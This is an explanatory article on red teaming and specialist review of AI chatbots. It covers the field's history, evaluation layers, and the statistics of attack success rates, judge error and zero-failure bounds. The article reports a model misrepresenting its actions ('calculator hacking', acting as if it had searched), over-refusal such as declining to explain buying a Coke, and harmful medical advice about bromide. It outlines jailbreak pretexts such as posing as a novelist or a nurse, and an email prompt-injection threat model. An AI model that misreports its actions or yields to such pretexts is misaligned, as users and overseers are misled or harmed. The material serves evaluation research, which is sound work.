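# Adversarial testing and specialist review of AI systems, and what they miss about real human use

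## What baseline tests of AI systems are

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) usually test a new system before they release it. One method is adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system behave in ways it should not. Another is specialist review, in which people qualified in a field, such as physicians or biologists, judge the system's answers. Together these methods provide a baseline, which is what controlled tests establish about a system before anyone measures its effects on real users. Developers use the findings to decide what to fix before release and publish some of them. It is much less clear what the findings show about ordinary people using the system for their own purposes, often for months.

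### One chatbot, four questions

Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot that answers questions about health. Four things about this chatbot are easy to confuse.

Some baseline tests check whether the underlying model reliably gives correct information when someone asks for it, such as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. Testers usually check this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed answers.

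Tests also examine what people can get a chatbot to produce. A chatbot may refuse a plain request for the lethal dose of a drug, then give the figure to a user who claims to be writing a crime novel. It could produce the figure all along, but its refusal covered only some ways of asking. Adversarial testers look for the ways of asking that get past refusals, and often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as having worked.

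Specialists also rate the answers AI systems give. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026), an Irish Times article, reports a test in which a fifth of the replies from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were rated "highly problematic". That figure does not measure how many people would have believed the bad replies, or how many worried readers would have misunderstood the good ones.

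Finally, relying on a chatbot can harm a person. The Digital Trends article *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* retells a case from a paper in the journal Nature Health. A 60-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet, and the reply was to swap table salt for sodium bromide. He did so and ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning, hallucinations and paranoia. His doctors could not see the conversation, which made it very hard to work out what had gone wrong. Kaicheng Yang, the paper's lead author, worries most about this lack of a record. A drug's harmful effects can be logged in a reporting system, but only the user and the company that runs the chatbot may have access to a chat.

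The bromide case also shows why the four questions need separate answers. A sentence that names bromide as a substitute for chloride could be acceptable in a chemistry lesson. It became dangerous because of who asked, why he asked, and what he did next, and a reviewer who saw only the sentence would know none of this. A bad answer can also cause no harm, as when a user reads a wrong dose and then checks the packet.

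### The basic terms

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model from a system. It defines a model as an algorithm or statistical model that makes predictions or decisions after training on data, and a system as one or more models joined to other components, such as software, hardware and an interface. In the health chatbot, the model generates the text. The system might also include a filter that blocks some requests, a search tool, and a screen that displays an emergency line's number.

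A test result for one version of an AI system may not hold for another. A developer can give testers an early version of the model with no safeguards, and Ahmad and colleagues note that this is useful for learning what the model can do without them. But testers learn little from it about how safe the finished product will be. Testing the released product solves that problem, but by then the public already has access to it.

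Adversarial testing of the health chatbot might involve a tester who poses as a nurse to get instructions for an overdose, or a program that sends thousands of rewordings of the same forbidden request. Specialist review might involve a cardiologist who rates each of the chatbot's replies about chest pain for accuracy and safety. The same person can do both. For medicine, Ahmad and colleagues suggest that testers look for over-confident answers and invented citations, and a tester needs some medical knowledge to recognise either.

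Both methods are usually isolated tests, which examine the system's output while no real user pursues a goal or bears a consequence. For example, a cardiologist might review a reply about chest pain without having chest pain. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study in The Lancet that instead tested a chatbot with actual patients. Between April and November 2025, researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave patients who had booked an urgent appointment access to AMIE, Google's medical chatbot. AMIE asked about symptoms, collected a medical history and offered possible diagnoses, while clinicians watched and could step in. In the 98 interactions that the researchers analysed, the clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety. The researchers flagged one hallucination (a false statement made up by the model)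 and gave a clinical clarification in five cases.

The patients and their complaints were real, so the study was not an isolated test. However, a clinician watched each patient, and each had an appointment with a doctor afterward. The results are encouraging for that arrangement, but they provide little evidence about people who use the chatbot alone at home with no appointment.

Two further terms describe how a test can mislead. Construct validity is whether a test measures the thing it claims to measure. Suppose the company reports a "safety score" for its health chatbot, and the score is the percentage of dangerous requests that the chatbot refuses. A chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly, and it would also turn away a parent asking whether a child has swallowed too many tablets. The score measures refusal, which is at best a part of safety. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues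 (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, give a real example from tests of stereotyping in language models. The tests counted associations between pairs of words, and some of the pairs turned out to be as innocent as "Norwegian" and "salmon". (They use the label "internal validity" for this kind of fault.)

External validity is whether a result holds outside the test conditions. Physicians may be right to rate the health chatbot highly on complete, well-written questions, but those ratings may not hold when patients write half a sentence and leave out the medicine they are taking. Poor construct validity is a different problem because it makes a score misleading even under the test conditions.

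### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when it had teams probe the security of classified systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US military created formal red team units and taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind their own plans. The term therefore came to cover two different activities, imitating an attacker and questioning one's own side.

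AI developers borrowed mostly from computer security. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defined a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, organisation or technical system, often by people who adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. It recommended that AI developers run such exercises and share what they learned. A growing number of industry laboratories already had red teams by then, but according to the paper, good practice was at an early stage and few developers had the relevant expertise.

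In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws in its image generator, DALL-E 2, before release, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports on harm from AI. Ahmad and colleagues date OpenAI's regular use of external red teaming from DALL-E 2's launch. In August 2022, the company began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, the language model it released the following year. OpenAI (2023) reports in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that more than 50 took part, from fields including healthcare, chemistry, law, education and nuclear risk.

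OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of that exercise. It had chosen people for their research or professional experience, so the group leaned towards the highly educated and towards English-speaking Western countries. The company also acknowledged that its assessment of harmful content did not consider the context of use, which plays a key role in whether content does harm. Much of the later criticism of baseline testing builds on this second limit.

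In 2023 red teaming became a matter of public policy. DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red teaming exercise ever. A US executive order defined AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, and required some developers to share their results. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the government has since rescinded the order.

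By then people were using the term loosely. For language models, it increasingly meant provoking the model into an undesired or incorrect answer, no matter who did it or why. In response, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions that any exercise should answer, including what is being tested, which threat model applies (who is attacking, with what goals, access and resources) and what counts as success. For the health chatbot, a teenager looking for a lethal dose and a fraudster writing advertisements for a fake cure would call for quite different tests.

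Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has shrunk to a search for flaws in a finished model. A red team in the older sense would have met before anyone built the health chatbot and asked whether a chatbot was a sensible way to give medical advice.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed sorting evaluations into three layers by what they examine, which helps show where the two methods fit. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, including its outputs. The human interaction layer covers what happens, and to whom, when people use the system. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, some of which appear only once very many people use the system.

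| Layer | A question about the health chatbot | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does it state a wrong dose? | Benchmarks, human rating of outputs, adversarial testing |
| Human interaction | Do users believe the wrong dose and act on it? | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of use |
| Systemic impact | Do people in general consult doctors less, or trust health information less? | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts |

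Specialist review and adversarial testing both belong to the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues list medical expertise among the kinds of knowledge that human raters can bring, but a physician who rates a reply is still examining an output. They say adversarial testing can also provide evidence about human interaction if researchers study the tester instead of the output and measure how hard it is for a person to extract something harmful. Apart from this exception, evaluation at the human interaction layer always needs human participants, and in 2023 they considered language models that simulate participants too immature to rely on.

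An evaluator can work on all three layers at once, and they are not ranked. Weidinger and colleagues regard capability tests as critical for safety, because a chatbot that often states wrong doses is an early warning of harm, but they object to stopping there. When they collected the safety evaluations known to them in October 2023, they found that most tested capability and that evaluations of human interaction or systemic impact were rare. They did not claim that the collection was complete, and it is now three years old. Since then, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, has piloted tests with ordinary users alongside red teaming.

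The scheme is still in use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on how to treat disagreement among human raters, restates it. The worry behind the scheme also remains. The 2026 International AI Safety Report finds that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict how AI systems perform in the real world, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

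### The argument that isolated tests miss the harm

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) offers a three-part explanation of why that might be so. The paper concerns interaction harms, which arise from a person's exchange with a system and may not be visible in any single answer. Some of the criticism comes from inside the industry, since co-author Lama Ahmad of OpenAI is also the lead author of the company's account of external red teaming.

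Most evaluations are static, meaning they judge the output for a fixed input, usually one reply to one prompt. Real use runs over many turns and many occasions, and small effects can add up. For example, a woman might write to a health chatbot about her anxiety every evening for six months. Each reply is kind and medically sound, and a reviewer would pass every one, but she keeps putting off a visit to a doctor. Ibrahim and colleagues list this pattern, in which reliance on an empathetic model delays professional help, among their examples of unintended harm.

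Their distinction between static and interactive tests does not depend on whether a human or a machine does the testing. A physician who rates single replies is running a static test. A test in which a program plays a user over a long conversation can count as interactive, as long as someone has checked its findings against real people. Red teamers often go beyond single prompts and may push a chatbot over many turns, but they generally assume a user with bad intentions, which the woman with anxiety does not have.

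Second, common evaluations don't account for differences between users. Researchers or paid online workers write the prompts, and the results are then applied to everyone. But people differ in expertise, language and state of mind. A nurse will question the health chatbot differently from a frightened parent, and the chatbot may respond differently to each. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which models varied their refusals of dangerous requests according to who the user appeared to be, and produced more toxic replies to African American English than to Standard American English. If a system responds differently to different users, a test with a narrow set of users can completely miss some of its behaviour, as well as misjudge how people react to it.

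The third part concerns construct validity. Common evaluations measure a system's output, but interaction harms are effects on people. A reviewer may correctly identify manipulative language in a reply without establishing that the reply changed anyone's decision. To detect such effects, researchers have to measure what people believe, decide and feel, and how dependent they become.

Ibrahim and colleagues concede that static tests are effective at detecting harmful content, such as toxic or illegal text. If the health chatbot gives instructions for a fatal overdose, a competent reader can recognise the problem from the text, so testers don't need to recruit participants. They think static tests could also be useful for subtler harms. Once an experiment with people has linked a pattern in a chatbot's replies to an effect on its users, testers can search for that pattern in later models with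 little effort. The dispute is therefore about which harms a reader can recognise from the text alone.

The paper by Ibrahim and colleagues supports its argument with examples from other people's research. It does not compare test scores with what later happened to users, so the three parts of the argument are best treated as claims to test against evidence. The first would gain support if chatbots that behaved well in single replies went wrong over long conversations, and the second if results changed markedly with the kind of person asking. Testing the third requires a direct comparison between how well a chatbot does in isolated tests and how well people do with its help. Researchers at Oxford set out to make that comparison in a medical trial with members of the public. If high scores reliably accompanied better decisions by users, the third objection would lose most of its practical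 force, and developers could rely on the baseline far more than Ibrahim and colleagues think they should.

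## How adversarial testing works and what its scores measure

Readers need to know what a system's test scores measure before they can compare them with how well its users do. The usual score in adversarial testing is the attack success rate. The company behind the health chatbot might announce that attacks now succeed 4% of the time, down from 12% for the previous version. The chatbot may have become safer, or the testers may have made fewer attempts, targeted different harms, or changed how they decide whether an attempt has worked.

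### The steps of an exercise

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, outlines the steps that most exercises with generative AI follow. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence so that the developer can fix the system and test later ones. Decisions at each step can change the final score.

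The organisers begin by choosing which harms to look for and writing a threat model. A guide to testing tools from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives two examples. In one, a company has connected an AI assistant to its email and private data, and an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to pass the data on. In the other, a member of the public asks a general chatbot for legal advice, acts on a false answer and is fined. CSET's idea of a threat model therefore includes ordinary users harmed by accident as well as deliberate attacks.

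The threat model determines which tests are worth running and which answers count as failures. CSET uses the analogy of a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. The bank might give the team lockpicks if it fears burglars, but personnel files would be more useful if it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault. If a team with lockpicks failed to get in, the bank would still not know how easily its employees could be fooled.

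Some harms are also much harder to define than others. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer and colleagues, sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they studied. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that people generally agree about, such as leaks of private information. When people dispute a risk, two testers can read the same answer and disagree about whether the attack worked, unless the organisers have decided beforehand what counts as a success.

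Testers differ in how much access and time they get. Most send the model prompts and read its answers, as an outside programmer would. Some specialists also get a version without safeguards, and some automated methods need the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training. In the six industry and public exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, paid online workers and visitors to live events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two exercises with specialists ran for six or seven months. Ideally, testers' access and time should resemble those of the attacker in the threat model. Few teenagers using the health chatbot on their phones could carry out an attack that requires the model's parameters, but such an attack would matter a great deal if the company planned to publish the model for anyone to download.

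The testers then make their attempts, by hand or with a program. A person can write a prompt, read the answer and adjust the next prompt. A program can send a fixed list of prompts, have another language model invent new ones, or keep altering a prompt until it succeeds. CSET surveyed 23 testing tools and related resources and found that most of the tools that run tests put prepared prompts through a fixed sequence of steps. These tools can process many prompts quickly. However, a tool working from a fixed list cannot follow up on a partly successful answer as a person would, so it may miss failures that appear only after several turns.

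A person, a program or a language model can judge the answers. A simple program might search for certain words and count any answer containing "I can't help with that" as a refusal. A language model is better than such a program at picking up meaning and much faster than a human reader. More than half of the evaluation tools in CSET's survey offered AI judges, while none explicitly provided for human scoring. The survey found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the AI judges were.

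The organisers usually combine these judgements into an attack success rate. A single number makes it easy to compare two versions of a system, but the developer needs the full log of prompts and answers to see which prompts worked and how bad the answers were.

Finally, the developer fixes what the testers found and tests again. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that organisations track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. For example, a fix may make the model too cautious. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which a language model refused to provide information on buying a can of Coke. A retest should therefore include harmless requests as well as the old attacks.

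### What different testers find

Organisers of adversarial tests can hire specialists, invite members of the public, pay online workers or use programs. Many combine these, and the choice affects what they find.

Specialists tend to explore fewer risks in more depth. They usually have more time than other testers, and they know which questions in their field are worth asking. A toxicologist could ask the health chatbot about drug interactions that most people would never think of. But the organisers decide which fields to recruit from, and a team of toxicologists and cybersecurity experts may never look at what the chatbot tells people with eating disorders.

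Members of the public may bring more varied experience, but short sessions push them towards whatever is easiest. Feffer and colleagues report that testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model produced it readily, and may have left harder areas completely untested. In 2022 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a set of 38,961 attacks from an exercise with paid online workers. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) cites that exercise as evidence that such workers can reuse templates, for example by asking for a mean remark that begins with a given word, which adds many attacks but tests little that is new. The number of attacks in an exercise is therefore a poor guide to how much of the system it has tested.

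This may be a problem with the working conditions more than with the public. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined gave a large group of non-specialists both open-ended instructions and plenty of time. Such a group might well explore more, but specialists would still have to assess some of what it found.

Automated attackers have the clearest advantage when the goal is fixed and there are many possible approaches. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that 69.5% of automated attempts at a set of challenges succeeded, compared with 47.6% of manual attempts. People sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning, and when they succeeded they were often faster, by a factor of about five in the median case. Each challenge had a preset goal, so these figures do not measure who is better at noticing a harm that nobody had thought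 to list.

Programs with access to a model's internals can also discover strange-looking inputs that work very well but that human testers often miss, according to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). The same paper cites evidence, from early 2025 or before, that the most capable language models did about as well as experienced human testers when they played the attacker. The models have improved a lot since.

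An automated attacker still depends on a definition of success that someone gives it. Feffer and colleagues note that when language models test other language models for offensive replies, the program that detects those replies was trained on existing datasets, which cover only certain kinds of offence. Such an attacker can produce a million prompts and still miss every other kind. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* sensibly recommends that people choose the strategy and programs carry it out at scale.

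### Backgrounds, languages and strain

Even when a program sends the prompts, people usually decide what the prompts are about. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. The practitioners' disciplines shaped whether they treated the task as open exploration or as classification. The interviews also suggest that practitioners tend to overlook who the user is, what kind of exchange is taking place and in what context.

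Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that institutions in richer countries create most of these collections, and that most of the prompts are in English. They also mention that language models judged speakers of African American English more harshly in criminal cases. Prompts written only in Standard American English would not reveal this bias. Attackers can also exploit languages in which a model has had little training.

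Recruiting a more varied team helps only if the variety matches the risk. For the health chatbot, the company might want testers who speak the languages its patients speak at home and testers who know the street names of drugs, and a team drawn from ten countries could still include neither.

The work can also be hard on the people who do it. A tester who checks whether a chatbot will produce racist abuse or encourage suicide has to ask for such material, often many times, and read it. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, cite studies showing that repeated exposure to harmful material has psychologically harmed content moderators and online workers. They found little or no research on red teamers themselves, who often work under non-disclosure agreements. The comparison with moderators seems reasonable, but it is uncertain how far it holds, because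 moderators review what other people have posted, while red teamers help create the material they read. This could make the experience better or worse.

Strain on testers may also affect the results. They could avoid the subjects they find most upsetting, or stop early, and the score would not show it. Automation reduces how much harmful text people have to read, but someone still needs to read a sample to check an AI judge's accuracy.

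### What an attack success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft offer a way to tell when two attack success rates are comparable. They start from an analogy with drug trials. When 65% of the patients in a trial survive for three years on a new drug, doctors care about the figure because it helps them estimate how later patients will do. An attack success rate likewise estimates something beyond the attacks in the test, but studies often fail to define what it estimates.

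Chouldechova and colleagues define it using a more exact threat model with three components. The success criteria are a rule for deciding, without error, whether an answer to a given harmful request counts as undesirable behaviour. The distribution of goals specifies the harmful requests of interest and the weight of each. The conditions cover everything else that governs the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information.

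For the health chatbot, the success criteria might count any answer that would help a person overdose as a successful attack. The goals might be requests for the lethal doses of common medicines, weighted by how often people misuse each one. The conditions might limit the attacker to one message from an ordinary account.

Once testers have specified all this, there is a definite quantity to estimate, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. For one attempt per goal it is

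α = P[s(R, G) = 1]

where G is a goal drawn at random from the distribution, R is the system's answer to the attack, and s is the success criteria, which give 1 for undesirable behaviour and 0 for anything else. Nobody can observe α directly. Testers have only a limited list of n goals in place of the full distribution, and a fallible judge, J, in place of the criteria. From these they calculate

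attack success rate = [J(R₁, G₁) + … + J(Rₙ, Gₙ)] / n

which is an estimate of α and may be a bad one.

An attack success rate doesn't measure the share of conversations that go wrong, because testers choose harmful requests as their goals and most people never make one. A rate of 18% on requests for lethal doses might correspond to a tiny fraction of the health chatbot's traffic. The rate also excludes patients who ask an innocent question and misunderstand a good answer, because testers don't include such cases in their lists.

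According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the rates make sense to compare. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Neither condition helps if the quantity is poorly defined, as when a safety score counts only refusals.

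### How repeated attempts change the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison of two methods of attacking Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. An earlier study reported that one method succeeded on 89% of goals and the other on 31%, and concluded that the first was more effective. But the study generated 392 answers per goal for the first method and used a program to pick out the most promising, while for the second it generated a single final answer per goal. The two rates therefore estimated different things, as two-year and three-year survival rates do.

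To test how much repetition matters, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from another study and sampled 50 answers to each from a version of Llama 2, without using any special attack. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one of the 50 answers as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the other study had reached 88% on the same model, also with around 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power can come from trying many times. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the percentages would differ for current models, but more tries would still raise the chance of at least one success.

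Suppose that a prompt has a 1% chance of producing the unwanted behaviour each time someone sends it. This chance is its elicitation probability. The chance that an attempt fails is 0.99, so the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. With 392 attempts it rises to 98%. A developer could truthfully describe the same chatbot as failing 1% of the time or 63% of the time, depending on how many tries the testers allow.

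The effect of repetition also depends on how failures are spread across requests. Suppose two chatbots are each tested on 100 forbidden requests, and each has an expected attack success rate of 1% when testers try every request once. On the first chatbot, every request has a 1% chance of working. On the second, one request always works and the other 99 never do. If testers try each request 100 times and count it as successful when any attempt works, the expected rate rises to 63% for the first chatbot and stays at 1% for the second. A persistent attacker with a particular goal would usually do better against the first, but the second is more dangerous if the one request that works is common.

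Each of these ways of counting is valid in itself, but it is a mistake to compare a single-try rate with a rate over many tries. The chance of failure on a single try is more relevant to someone who asks once and gives up, while the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is more relevant to someone determined to get an answer.

### How bad prompts and bad judges distort it

Even when two rates estimate comparable things, the test can measure them badly, sometimes because of its prompts. The 160 requests in the experiment were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that many did not, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case and clearly would not in two, while the other seven were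 borderline. A model that answered all ten would have received a rate of 100% for political misuse, even though only one of those answers would clearly break the policy. For the same reason, the 83% in their own experiment is a limited measure of danger, though the point about repetition still holds.

Judges introduce another error, which can be large. Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks and 10% succeed. A judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 10% of the failures will count 180 successes, 90 real and 90 false, when there were actually 100.

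- Of the 100 attacks that succeed, the judge catches 90.
- Of the 900 attacks that fail, the judge wrongly flags 90.

The testers therefore report 180 successes in 1,000, or 18%, when the true figure is 10%. Half of the successes they report are not successes at all. In general, if the judge catches a share t of true successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, the rate to expect is

t × α + f × (1 − α)

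which here is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Because most attacks fail, even a small share of wrongly flagged failures adds up.

By the same formula, if the developer halves the true rate from 10% to 5%, the reported rate falls only from 18% to 14%. If the developer eliminates the failures, the testers will still report about 10%. Someone who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing by t − f. For the original 18%, this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.10, the true rate before the fix. The correction works only if the error rates are right for the system under test.

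That is a serious limitation, because a judge may be better at reading one system's answers than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the average measured success rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. Researchers testing real systems noticed a similar problem. Their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

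The company that announced a fall from 12% to 4% would therefore need to show that it used comparable goals and the same number of attempts for both versions, and that its judge was about equally reliable on each. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for every system and, where it matters, for every method of attack. They found that published studies rarely do so, and that many are unclear even about how the rate was calculated.

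### What the method establishes, and whether it can carry policy

These criticisms don't apply to much of adversarial testing, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. Testers often need only examples of failure, not a failure rate. If the health chatbot gives clear instructions for a fatal overdose even once, and a competent reader agrees that the answer is dangerous, the company knows that this can happen, however unusual the prompt was.

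A good record also helps the developer find out how the failure arises. If the testers have kept the prompts, settings and system version, the developer can change one thing at a time and see what makes the difference. The developer might find that the chatbot refuses a direct question but answers once the conversation has turned to fiction, or that its filter works only in English, and each finding suggests a different fix.

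The developer can then repeat the attack to see whether the fix stops it. If the failure was rare, this takes many attempts. If a prompt worked 1% of the time, a single attempt would produce no failure 99% of the time even if the developer had changed nothing. Many attempts without a failure are good evidence that the fix stops the known attack, but they do not show that it stops other versions of it. A wide search that finds no failures at all is even harder to interpret.

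Governments have wanted more than this from adversarial testing. The rescinded US executive order relied on it heavily, and Singh and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose what adversarial testing they do. Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming is too loosely defined for such a role. The exercises they studied differed in their purpose, what they examined and who did the testing, and often had no specific threat model. The executive order didn't specify who should take part, what resources they should have, or what should happen to the findings. Feffer and colleagues write that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

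Their six cases partly support the charge. Organisers made specific examples of harmful behaviour public in only three, and none disclosed the full cost. Developers proposed or applied fixes, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. None of the exercises led to a decision against release. Feffer and colleagues suspect a conflict of interest, since a company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend holding back a product, while outside testers usually lack the power to stop it. The cases concern systems from 2023 or earlier. The evidence comes from public documents, so the companies may have done more than they disclosed. Still, firms with experience of red teaming were among those that asked the US government for clearer guidance.

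The main defence of red teaming is that human testers and automated attackers keep finding ways to get dangerous help from leading AI systems. Many researchers therefore regard it as a central part of risk assessment, while accepting that a red team will sometimes miss things. Feffer and colleagues' own evidence supports this defence. In all six of their cases, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they recommend that developers keep using it alongside other evaluations.

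This is a strong reason for developers to do red teaming, but a weaker answer to the complaint about policy. A tester doesn't need an agreed definition of red teaming to show that a chatbot gives out lethal doses, but a regulator who requires red teaming does, because otherwise a company could comply with either an afternoon of testing by its own staff or six months of work by outside specialists. Feffer and colleagues propose that companies report, at a minimum, the resources they used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what they did about the findings, and what other evaluations they carried out. If companies also had to state the threat model, the number of attempts per goal and the judge's error rates, a regulator could much more easily tell a serious exercise from a token one.

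## What can be concluded when testing finds no failure

A single tester who gets the health chatbot to give instructions for an overdose shows the company that this can happen. If a thousand testers try and fail, the company can only put a probable upper limit on how often the chatbot gives such instructions, and that limit applies only to prompts produced in the same way as the testers' prompts.

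### The rule of three

Suppose that a share p of the chatbot's conversations go wrong, and that testers draw n conversations at random from ordinary use. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

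(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 conversations with no failures is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero.

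If testers find no failure in 3,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, but a much lower rate can still cause a lot of harm. Suppose the true rate is one in a million. The chance that all 3,000 conversations go well is then 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.7%, so the testers would almost certainly find nothing. But if the public has ten million conversations with the chatbot every day, about ten a day will go wrong. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, the testers would need three million conversations without a failure.

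The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. Suppose testers collect 3,000 conversations by sending each of 30 prompts 100 times. If failure depends mostly on the prompt, these conversations provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones would, and the bound is about 10%.

If the judge misses half of all failures, each failure is half as likely to appear in the results, so the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, to 0.2% for 3,000 independent conversations.

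### Why failed attacks don't limit failures in ordinary use

Adversarial testers look for the prompts most likely to cause trouble rather than drawing prompts at random. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

Suppose one in every 10,000 conversations with the health chatbot is a request for a lethal dose, and the chatbot complies with 20% of these requests. One in every 100 is a question about medicine for a child, and the chatbot states a dangerous dose in one of every 1,000 replies to these questions. Ten million conversations a day would include 1,000 requests for lethal doses, with 200 failures, and 100,000 questions about children's medicine, with 100 failures. The chatbot would therefore fail in 300 conversations a day, or 0.003% of the total.

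Testers who try only requests for lethal doses would report an attack success rate of 20%, thousands of times the rate in ordinary use. If the company then fixed this problem completely, the testers would report 0%, but the chatbot would still give dangerous doses for children 100 times a day. A rate of 0% on the testers' prompts is therefore not an upper bound on the overall failure rate.

If experts look for a failure and can't make the chatbot produce it, ordinary people may not produce it either, since a skilled attacker will probably try harder than a casual user. But this doesn't show that the chatbot will correctly answer a question nobody tested, such as one about a child's medicine.

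Figures from OpenAI show that this happens in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two kinds of evidence about successive GPT-5 models. One was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other was the rate at which each model misbehaved in a sample of ChatGPT conversations after release. These are some of the results for GPT-5.2 and its successor, GPT-5.4:

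| Type of unwanted content | Failures on chosen prompts, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Failures per 100,000 replies in use, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |

Neither model produced extremist content in response to the chosen prompts, but both produced some for users, and the newer model produced more. For violent wrongdoing, the test result got slightly worse while the rate in use fell by about a third. For hate, the test result and the rate in use moved in the same direction. Across the releases that Williams and colleagues studied, the rate in use for one of these types of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Results on the chosen prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in seven of those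 cases, which is about what would be expected by chance.

Williams and colleagues propose instead a test that uses a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model. They cut off each conversation after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies directly estimates the failure rate in use. This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the same 13 cases.

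Its estimates of the rates were less accurate. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model did about as well on average. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as how tools responded.

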